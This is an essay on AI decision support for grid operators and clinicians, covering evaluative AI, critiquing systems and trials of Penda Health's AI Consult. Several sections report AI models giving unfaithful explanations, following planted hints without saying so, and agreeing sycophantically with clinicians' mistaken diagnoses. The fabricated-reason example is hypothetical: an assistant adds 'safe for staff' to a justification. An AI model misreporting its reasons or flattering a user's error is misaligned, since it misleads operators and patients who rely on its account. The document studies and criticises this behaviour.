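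| What speaks for and against the operator's idea | Evidence in both directions | Will the overload end by 18:30, so that the battery is enough? | The wind farm's output is falling, which points to an early end. Customer demand is rising, which points the other way. A longer overload is still more likely |
| How sure the system is, and what it lacks | Probabilities that match its past record, and a list of missing data | How sure is the forecast, and what could it be missing? | The chance of an overload after 18:30 is two in three, and past forecasts at that level came true about two times in three. The system has no data on repair crews |
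| What the system is about to do | The plan it will carry out | What happens if nobody answers by 17:48? | A warning will sound at 17:46. The system will not start the gas plant without approval, so redispatch will come too late for 18:00 |

Operators may care about some of these more than others. In the flight-diversion study by Zhang and colleagues, the pilots mainly asked how the information fitted their intention. They asked less about how the AI worked, which most research on explaining AI assumes people want to know.

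### Facts, confidence and missing data

When an operator asks a factual question, a language model can make up a plausible number. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests a remedy on a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. The assistant's language model chooses which analysis to run but never writes numbers. It puts a reference where the number should go, and separate software replaces the reference with the value, unit and time from the database or simulator.

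With this arrangement, the data supported the numbers in all 199 answers in one test. When Mylonas and colleagues removed it, along with the assistant's other controls, the data supported the numbers in only 107 of the same model's 273 answers, or 39.2 per cent. In 30 runs the necessary data were missing, and the model made up values. The model was small, with 12 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably make up fewer values. Even with the arrangement, the model sometimes chose the wrong analysis or inputs, so a number that the data support may still not answer the operator's question.

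When a system states its confidence, the operator needs evidence that it is calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people in six groups of 18 answered questions about meals for diabetes with an AI system's help. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence levels, but not in the group that the AI prompted with reflective questions. The groups were small and the participants were not clinicians, so this is only weak evidence that a plain statement of confidence can help more than a longer exchange.

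Even a calibrated probability reflects only the data the system has, so a good answer about confidence also lists what is missing. For example, an operator who is told that the system has no data on repair crews knows whom to call.

### Evaluative AI

The answer to "why switching and not redispatch?" gives little help to an operator who disagrees with the system's choice. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, observes that explanations of this kind justify the system's own choice. They give reasons for rejecting another option, but not what might make it the right choice.

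Miller explains the alternative by contrasting two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to decide, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence hardly ever gives an opinion. Instead, Prudence asks what you are proposing and offers evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other idea you raise until you decide. Miller calls decision support like Prudence's "evaluative AI". The person picks the hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The system may help shorten a long list of options, but it need not recommend one.

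The argument for this design rests on how people reason. A doctor notices symptoms, thinks of conditions that could explain them, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on one until new evidence arrives. If a machine offers a diagnosis, the doctor also has to work out why the machine produced it. Explanations help with that extra task, whereas evidence about the conditions helps the doctor diagnose the patient. Miller also expects people to fixate less on one answer if the system doesn't recommend one.

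When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The poll is weak evidence of what they would use at work. Miller cites experiments in which making people think before they saw a recommendation slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked those designs least.

Miller limits evaluative AI to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up fairly rarely, leave time to explore and have an accountable human. Prudence would be no use to a dairy worker who gets 144 alarms a day, but it might be useful to the grid operator who has twenty minutes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as an application of evaluative AI in a control room, though GridOptions fits that description only partly because its menu is fixed.

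Taken strictly, evaluative AI is also only half of a joint decision, because the system never puts forward an idea of its own.

### Weighing the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a tool of this kind around a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, it is

log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The top line is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom line is its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive result supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the evidence makes no difference.

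Suppose the operator's hypothesis is that the overload will end by 18:30. In past storms, overloads ended that early one time in four, so the odds before looking at any evidence are 1 to 3. The system then finds two relevant facts:

| Evidence | Probability if the overload ends early | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wind farm's output is falling | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | +1.10 |
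| Customer demand is rising | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Both together | | | 1.5 | +0.41 |

The evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, which turns 1 to 3 into 1 to 2, so the probability of an early end rises from 25 to 33 per cent. On balance the evidence favours the hypothesis, but it is still less likely than not. An operator who saw only the two weights, a long bar in favour and a shorter one against, could easily conclude that the battery will be enough. The display therefore needs to include the starting odds. Le and colleagues note that the hypothesis with the most evidence is the most probable only if all the hypotheses started out equally likely.

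Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This means that once we know whether the overload will end early, knowing the wind farm's output would not help us predict demand. If the system counted a second sensor at the same wind farm as new evidence, it would multiply by 3 again and get odds of 3 to 2 in favour, so a duplicate reading would make the battery look like a good choice.

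Le and colleagues' tool treats the features of a house as independent in this way, although houses with good kitchens are presumably also better built. With more than two hypotheses, adding the weights is an approximation even if the features are independent within each hypothesis, because "not expensive" mixes cheap houses with medium-priced ones. A person can still apply their own judgement by scaling each weight by how important the feature is. For example, a doctor examining a picture of a mole could set the weight for dense hair to zero.

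The doctor has to understand what the system's evidence refers to. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for skin-cancer images in two versions. One gives its evidence names such as "irregular pigmentation", while the other uses only the labels "Feature 1" to "Feature 8", with example images. The two versions classify images about equally well, but a dermatologist can dispute a named feature far more easily. Clinicians have not yet tested the tool.

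*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the list of weights with a network of arguments. Each argument has a strength and can support or attack others, so one piece of evidence can undermine another. In a medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. The calculation gives antivirals and antibiotics 0.40 each and a bronchodilator 0.31. People can contest the result by changing a strength or adding an argument.

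This would let the grid operator add "a crew is in the substation" as an argument against switching, which a fixed set of features doesn't allow. But a crew's presence should rule out switching altogether, and if arguments have graded strengths, a new objection may only lower the score for switching. Yin and colleagues propose a research programme and report no tests on people.

### Two experiments on evidence without recommendations

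Le and colleagues tested their tool on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, while a second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third, "hypothesis-driven" group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the prediction. By design, the AI was wrong about half the houses.

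Participants spread 100 points over the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| What people saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% | 17.9 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.30 | 54% | 41% | 18.6 |
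| Evidence on all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% | 18.1 |

People with evidence on all three prices made better estimates than either of the other groups and took no longer. They followed far fewer of the AI's mistakes than the people who saw a prediction, but missed slightly more of its correct answers.

Whether that trade is good depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, showing them its prediction would lead to more correct answers than withholding it once the model was right in about three cases out of four, or even fewer. The result supports withholding a mediocre system's recommendations much more than an excellent one's.

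*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a less encouraging result. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts, such as age, education and part-time work, about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. Of the five groups of participants, only the "evaluative AI" group had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against.

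| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that a person would get by answering "50 per cent" every time, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Kornowicz concludes that people engaged only superficially with the evidence, though 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened it in every round. They usually opened both sides within seconds of each other, which looks more like routine than like testing an idea. When asked afterwards how they had decided, people in that group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. The evidence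 may have replaced some of their own thinking.

Several differences in design could explain why the experiments disagree:

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the AI | Wrong in half the cases | Right about 15 of 20 individuals |
| Form of the recommendation | A price band | A probability |
| Evidence | On display | On request in the evaluative group |
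| Group without AI | No | Yes |

The form of the recommendation probably matters a good deal. Kornowicz's participants saw a probability, which shows the system's uncertainty, and someone who copied it would have scored about 0.178. Le and colleagues' participants saw only a price band, so evidence about the other bands was their main clue to how uncertain the system was. Evidence for and against may also be more useful with three options than with two, because with two, evidence against one answer is evidence for the other.

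The results also conflict less than the headline findings suggest. In Kornowicz's experiment, the closest match to Le and colleagues' main comparison is between evidence alone and evidence with a recommendation. Evidence alone scored better there too, by 0.016, compared with 0.023 in the house-price study. With only four estimates per person, an experiment designed to detect medium-sized effects could easily miss a difference that small. The evaluative group may have done worse because its evidence was behind a button, though the data can't establish that. Miller designed evaluative AI for experts who have to answer for their decisions, and neither study used such experts.

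A third experiment suggests that average scores can hide part of the effect. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some received recommendations, with or without explanations, from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Others explored evidence without a recommendation, or worked without AI. The groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they answered "present". Those who explored evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people without AI. Letting people explore alternatives alongside a recommendation did not prevent the shift, and neither did knowing more about the task.

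Benk and Miller regard the lower standard as a bias, but it isn't necessarily worse, because people without AI already strongly favoured answering "absent". For the grid operator, a change in either direction matters if nobody chose it, because missing an overload and reacting to a false one have very different consequences. Exploring evidence also took longer, at 49 seconds a puzzle compared with 29 for a recommendation alone.

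### Asking in conversation

Operators could put their questions to the system in a chat window. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and then made a final decision. One group received only the advice. The others could also explore explanations on a dashboard, in a scripted conversation, in a scripted conversation that steered them back to their own criteria, or by chatting with a language model (GPT-4).

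| Form of explanation | Agreed with the AI | Own answer wrong, AI right: switched | Own answer right, AI wrong: kept it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted conversation | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Steered conversation | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language model | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

The tests by He and colleagues support only a modest version of their conclusion that the conversational assistant improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard. Conversation did not significantly improve understanding, and it significantly raised trust on only one of three scales, and only compared with people who had no explanations. People who chatted with the language model understood significantly less well which features drove the AI's predictions than the other groups with explanations did.

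People still relied too much on the AI's advice. When they had the correct answer and the advice was wrong, people without explanations kept their answer 57 per cent of the time, compared with only 11 per cent for those who chatted with the language model. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel that they understand something better than they do. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who chatted with the model took two to three times as long as those without explanations.

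The available questions may be part of the problem. Participants could ask which features mattered most, what change would reverse the prediction, or what the AI would predict for a different applicant. These questions are all about the AI, and the answers give little evidence about whether this applicant will repay. The steered conversation borrowed from evaluative AI, but people still saw the AI's advice, so it did not test Miller's full proposal.

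Experts do better when the system's answers cite outside evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an assistant that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

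The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported the assistant's answer, and their reliance followed that judgement closely:

| | No source seemed to support the assistant | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: adopted its answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 35% |

Checking the sources was a sensible policy, because the assistant was right about 93 per cent of the time when physicians found support for its answer and 66 per cent when they didn't. But physicians who started with the right answer usually abandoned it when the sources appeared to support a wrong one. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The physicians had also seen the answer before they rated its sources, so a persuasive answer may have made the sources look better. The study had no group that received answers without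 citations, so it can't show how much of the improvement the citations caused.

Evidence from other medical studies is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. It also describes a later trial that found a modest improvement in patient-care tasks. How much of the case a physician types in doesn't seem to be decisive. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* compared physicians who pasted the whole case, pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or made short searches, and found that none of these approaches was associated with higher scores.

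Whether the question contains the physician's own theory may matter more. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight language models. Each model answered once from the case alone and again after reading a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, with instructions to do its own analysis. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with an expert's rose from 66 to 94 per cent after the models read the expert's notes.

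When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models named it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. A doctor could easily mistake an answer influenced by their own list for an independent second opinion. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was uncertain, and this restored the lost accuracy in all three.

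This is a difficulty for evaluative AI, which starts from the person's hypothesis. An operator who asks "The overload will be over by 18:30, won't it?" may get evidence selected to support that expectation. It is safer to ask for the forecast first and mention the battery afterwards.

### Do stated reasons match the real ones?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information passing from the question through the written reasoning to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the model can bypass the written reasoning, which may look convincing even though it didn't produce the answer.

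Researchers test for the shortcut by changing one stage and checking whether the next changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the methods of two early studies. Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the question, such as a suggested wrong answer, and found that it could change the model's answer without appearing in the stated reasons. Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the reasoning or replaced the text with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not depended on that text.

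Later work has found the same problem in newer models, though not in every case. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it, or kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the comparison used only one type of hint. Faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so a model that reasons faithfully on mathematics problems may not give faithful explanations in a control room.

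An employer can run a similar test on its own system. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor given as decisive in an explanation and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Suppose the grid assistant says it ranked switching first because the substation was clear. A tester enters a record of a crew inside and asks again. If switching still comes first, the stated reason was not the real one. The tester should also change factors missing from the explanation, such as the price of gas, because the explanation may have left out something that affected the ranking.

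### Why the operator needs the real reasons

In the substation accident, the operator approved switching at 17:44 and must later explain why. Suppose the operator had asked the assistant to justify switching, and it had replied that switching was fast, cheap and safe for staff. The program that ranked the remedies compared only time and cost. A separate language model wrote the reply and added staff safety because such explanations usually mention it.

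The operator has no reason to call the maintenance department, because the reply seems to have settled the matter. The operator later tells the injured worker, in good faith, that the system had checked for people. This is false, and it leads investigators to look for an error in crew records that the system never had. The operator can't properly answer for the decision, because one of the reasons for it was made up. The operator would have been better off if the system had reported that it couldn't explain its ranking, because the operator would have seen the gap.

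Fluent wording makes it harder to notice when a system has invented an answer. Some of the trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study of general practice, said that plausible, well-worded answers could be a source of bias, and three recalled cases in which they were at risk of being strongly influenced. Most participants insisted that responsibility stays with the physician.

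One could object that people rationalise too. An experienced colleague may recommend switching on instinct and think of the reasons afterwards, yet operators rely on colleagues all the time. Besides, the operator has to give good reasons for the decision, but these need not be the system's reasons. If the operator checks the line loadings and costs and finds that they favour switching, those are sound reasons however the system arrived at its ranking.

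This is right about everything the operator can check. But faithfulness matters most for what the operator has to take on trust, which under time pressure is a lot, including whether anyone looked for a crew. The operator can also hold a colleague accountable later for claiming to have checked the substation, but can't hold the assistant accountable for its claims.

For the ranking, designers can avoid much of the problem by not asking a language model to guess at another program's reasons. One way is to use Yin and colleagues' networks of arguments, where the system calculates the ranking from the same arguments it displays. The explanation is then faithful to the ranking, but if a language model supplied the arguments and their strengths, the network doesn't show where those came from.

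Another way is to treat reasons as Mylonas and colleagues treat numbers. In their assistant, the model still writes the commentary around the numbers. A stricter design would show a reason only if it appeared in the ranking program's records. The system could then say "safe for staff" only after a completed check of the crew records. Without that check, it would tell the operator that it had compared time and cost and had no information about people in the substation, and the operator would still have time to call.

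## How should the system evaluate the operator's own decisions?

An operator can get a truthful answer to every question and still make a poor decision. Suppose the operator of the overloaded line learns that the system has no data on repair crews, telephones the maintenance department and rules out switching. At 17:46 the operator decides to rely on the battery, forgetting that it runs for only half an hour. People rarely ask about things they feel sure of, so a system that only answers queries would not catch this mistake. A system that also gives a critique, meaning an evaluation of the operator's decision, could catch it in time.

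To share a decision fairly, the operator and the system have to check each other. The operator looks for what the system's data leave out, such as the crew, while the system looks for what a busy person may overlook, such as a limit on a distant line. If only the operator checks, nobody examines the operator's plan, even though the operator is responsible for it. The company also has a weak case for blaming the operator for a mistake that its equipment could have detected, if it never let the equipment warn anyone.

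The operator must also be able to reply to the critique. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, quotes the researcher Barry Silverman's description of critiquing as "a two-way communication". If the operator answers an objection with a fact the system lacked, such as the crew's presence, the system should drop the objection and recheck the remaining plans.

### From a choice to an objection

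Ordinary advisory software receives a description of the problem and produces a solution. A critiquing system, as Irandoust defines it, receives the problem and the user's own solution, and produces an evaluation of that solution. In a control room this could work as follows:

1. The operator enters a provisional choice before anyone carries it out, with a short reason if time allows.
2. The system checks the choice against fixed limits. Mussi and colleagues list limits on heat, voltage and stability for power grids, and note that some switches need a cooldown before they can operate again.
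3. The system simulates the choice and compares the predicted result with what the operator wants to achieve.
4. It compares the choice with the option it would have ranked first.
5. It stays silent, comments or objects.
6. The operator changes the plan or keeps it, and the system checks any new version.

Irandoust calls the two kinds of evaluation analytical and differential. An analytical critique tests the proposal itself, as in the second and third steps, while a differential critique compares the proposal with the system's own solution, as in the fourth step.

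An analytical critique of the battery plan would be that the battery runs out at 18:29, while the line is forecast to be overloaded until about 20:00. The operator can check this and act on it. A differential critique might be only that redispatch ranks higher, which gives the operator little reason to change the plan, especially as the ranking could result from incomplete data. The system should therefore object when a plan breaks a limit, but at most comment when it only ranks another plan higher.

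### When to interrupt

A system that objects at the slightest doubt catches more mistakes but also interrupts many operators who are right. Let p be the probability that a decision contains a serious error, B the loss that a warning would prevent if the error is real, and C the cost of interrupting someone who has made no error. A warning is worthwhile on average if

pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C)

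If an error costs €20,000 and a needless interruption costs €500, the system should interrupt when the probability that the operator is wrong exceeds 500 / 20,500, or about 2.4 per cent. By this calculation, it should interrupt even when it estimates a 97 per cent chance that the operator is right.

The calculation assumes that operators act on every correct warning, no matter how many false ones came before it. In the table, operators instead heed fewer alerts as more of them turn out to be false. The figures are invented and cover 1,000 decisions, 50 of which contain a serious error.

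| Threshold | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right | Share of alerts heeded | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 285 | 14% | 30% | 14 |
| Middle | 40 | 38 | 51% | 75% | 30 |
| High | 25 | 5 | 83% | 95% | 24 |

With the low threshold, the system detects nearly every error but corrects the fewest. The middle threshold does best here, but this result depends on how quickly operators lose patience, which an employer has to measure. A system can also use two thresholds, commenting quietly above the lower one and interrupting the operator above the higher one.

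### Critics before language models

Engineers were building critiquing systems in the 1980s. According to Irandoust, Perry Miller first used the word "critic" for such a program in 1986. (He worked on medical software and is not the Miller who proposed evaluative AI.) A critic for programs written in Lisp followed in 1987, and Silverman developed a general framework for building critics.

These researchers were reacting to two problems with expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the time. An expert system needed a complete description of the problem and failed on cases its builders hadn't foreseen. Its users could also only accept or reject its solution. A critic needs less knowledge, because it can detect that a plan breaks a limit without having to identify the best plan.

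A trial in blood testing examined what happens when that knowledge is insufficient. Before a transfusion, medical technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood so that the patient doesn't receive blood those antibodies would attack. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used a critiquing system with others who had no decision support. Across four cases, those who used the system made far fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005).

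In one case where the system's knowledge was incomplete, Guerlain and colleagues describe the improvement only as a "trend", so the critic seems to have done no harm, but its benefit is uncertain. A likely reason for the lack of harm is that the technologists had already begun their own analysis and still had it when the critic had nothing useful to add. People who start from a recommendation have no such analysis. A single case can't show that critics are generally safe beyond the limits of their knowledge.

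### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The best recent field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to review the clinicians' decisions during patient visits.

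The first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. The second version checks every visit. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the tool reviews everything written so far and returns one of three colours:

- **Green:** a tick, meaning that the tool has no concerns.
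- **Yellow:** a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up for serious concerns. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision as it is.

Penda had to revise the timing and the thresholds repeatedly. It first considered checking decisions when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to go back on them. An early threshold also produced red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were real but too common to fix in a busy clinic. Penda made that threshold more lenient, but a missing set of vital signs still triggered a red alert.

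Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. In one version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, so half-finished notes produced one pop-up after another. This loop was a small example of the harm that Woods warned in 1985 can follow when the machine controls the interaction.

Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below cover the main period, from March onwards. They are approximate because they are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

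| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The reduction in testing errors became uncertain once Korom and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, but the other three reductions did not. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 38 per cent of patients answered the call.

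The physicians saw only the written record, which is also what the tool checks. A clinician who adds a missing detail after an alert will score better even if the patient gets the same care. This could explain part of the improvement in histories, but it is a less convincing explanation for fewer wrong medicines. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

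A later trial measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a difference. The adjustment mattered because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did.

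Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. Failures were rarer than they had expected, which made a small benefit hard to detect. Simulations based on the results suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 of the visits did find better decisions with the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. But on specific measures, clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to feverish patients, or at diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition.

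A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a child's heart condition, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A few such cases could matter a great deal to the families without noticeably changing the average outcome across thousands of patients with coughs and fevers, most of whom get better anyway. The evidence therefore supports the view that critique improves decisions, as judged by other experts, but its benefit to patients remains unproved and is probably modest.

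### Warnings that clinicians ignored

Clinicians often did not fully follow the system's advice, even when it was correct. In the trial, an expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered their response justified in 28 per cent.

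The earlier study suggests that false alarms were only part of the reason. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. For comparison, the tool also ran in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, recording alerts but not displaying them. At first, both groups had rates of 35 to 40 per cent, although Penda had reviewed the alerts and found most of them good.

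Observers who sat with the clinicians found the tool was often slow, so its warnings arrived too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine. Penda's engineers cut the average response to under three seconds, and managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. The rate then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others. A battery warning in a control room is likewise useless if it appears after the deadline for the decision.

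These efforts also make it harder to isolate the tool's effect. During the first month, with training but no coaching, treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. The larger reductions came after coaching and performance feedback began, so they reflect the whole programme and not the software alone. The later trial had no added incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason so many alerts had little effect.

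### Reading the system's silence

Clinicians may also take a green tick to mean more than it does. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final colour for each visit with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with a testing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

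The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment, but not for the choice of tests. Physicians still found an error in a third of the treatments with a green tick. They disagreed with one another about many cases, so some of these mismatches may be their mistakes rather than the tool's. Even so, a clinician who treats green as approval will miss many errors.

The same danger exists in the substation. A green tick for switching would mean only that the plan is electrically sound, but an operator could easily read it as "safe". The display should therefore show what the system checked and what it had no data on, for example "line loading checked; no data on people in the substation".

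### When the critique is wrong

A critique can introduce an error as well as remove one, particularly when it suggests a remedy. AI Consult returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider, so it is also partly a recommender. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to request feedback.

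The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, or 7.8 per cent. In 118 records, the tool's feedback fully removed a risk in the clinician's first version. Clinicians changed nothing in 62 per cent of the records, yet 67 of the harmful recommendations, more than half, appeared in their final notes. Agweyu and colleagues call this an "asymmetric adoption" of harmful and beneficial advice.

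Penda's own staff had audited 100 cases from the first version and found no unsafe output. If 7.8 per cent of outputs were harmful, a random sample of that size would almost always contain at least one, so the two reviews probably applied different standards. An organisation that relies on a critic should have outsiders check the critic's output. In the later trial, about 4 per cent of red alerts were somewhat or clearly unsafe. That figure is lower, but it covers a newer version and only the most serious alerts.

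The system would reduce this risk if it first explained what is wrong with the operator's plan and suggested a replacement only if the operator asked for one. The operator would then have to think about the fault before seeing a solution. This takes longer, so it works better when a line will disconnect in 20 minutes than when it will disconnect in 60 seconds.

### A critic that always objects

Some designers make the system a devil's advocate that argues against whatever the person has chosen. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this role with two others in an experiment with 140 people recruited online. Each person sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, first alone and then with the AI's help. Working alone, people were right about 80 per cent of the time. The AI was right either 90 or 65 per cent of the time, and participants knew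 which.

The recommender gave its answer and highlighted the words for and against it. The analyser highlighted words for and against every category, and marked two categories as likely without choosing between them. The devil's advocate highlighted only words against the person's answer and pointed to an alternative, even when the AI's own answer matched the person's.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
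|---|---|---|
| Highest final accuracy | Recommender | Analyser, though clearly ahead only of the devil's advocate |
| Accepting the AI's mistakes | Less with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Less with the analyser or devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Missing the AI's correct answers | Least with the recommender | More with the devil's advocate |

The strong AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so the evidence for the finding about its mistakes is weak. Participants were sorting news, with no private information and nothing at stake beyond a one-dollar bonus. Still, the broad pattern agrees with the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, in which evidence without a prediction helped people working with a poor model.

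A more basic weakness of the devil's advocate is that it objects to every decision, right or wrong, so an objection alone is no evidence that the decision is wrong. The content of its objections might still help, but an operator who knows that the system always objects has good reason to stop reading them, just as with frequent false alarms.

Automatic opposition may still be useful in training or planning, where there is plenty of time and the aim is to find weaknesses. On the evening of the storm, the operator needs the system to object only when it has found a problem.

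### A critic that agrees too easily

Language models often have the opposite fault, sycophancy, which means leaning toward the user's opinion when the evidence doesn't support it. This is especially serious in a critic, because a critic must see the user's opinion to evaluate it. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, a clinician's mistaken list of diagnoses led GPT-4o and other models away from the correct diagnosis.

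AI Consult runs on GPT-4o and reads the clinician's notes before judging them. Lopez and colleagues used difficult published cases and different instructions, so their result may not carry over to Kenyan clinics. It is also reasonable for a model to shift somewhat toward a clinician's view, since an expert's opinion is evidence. But the result may explain why AI Consult sometimes gave mistaken diagnoses a green tick, and this explanation would be worth testing.

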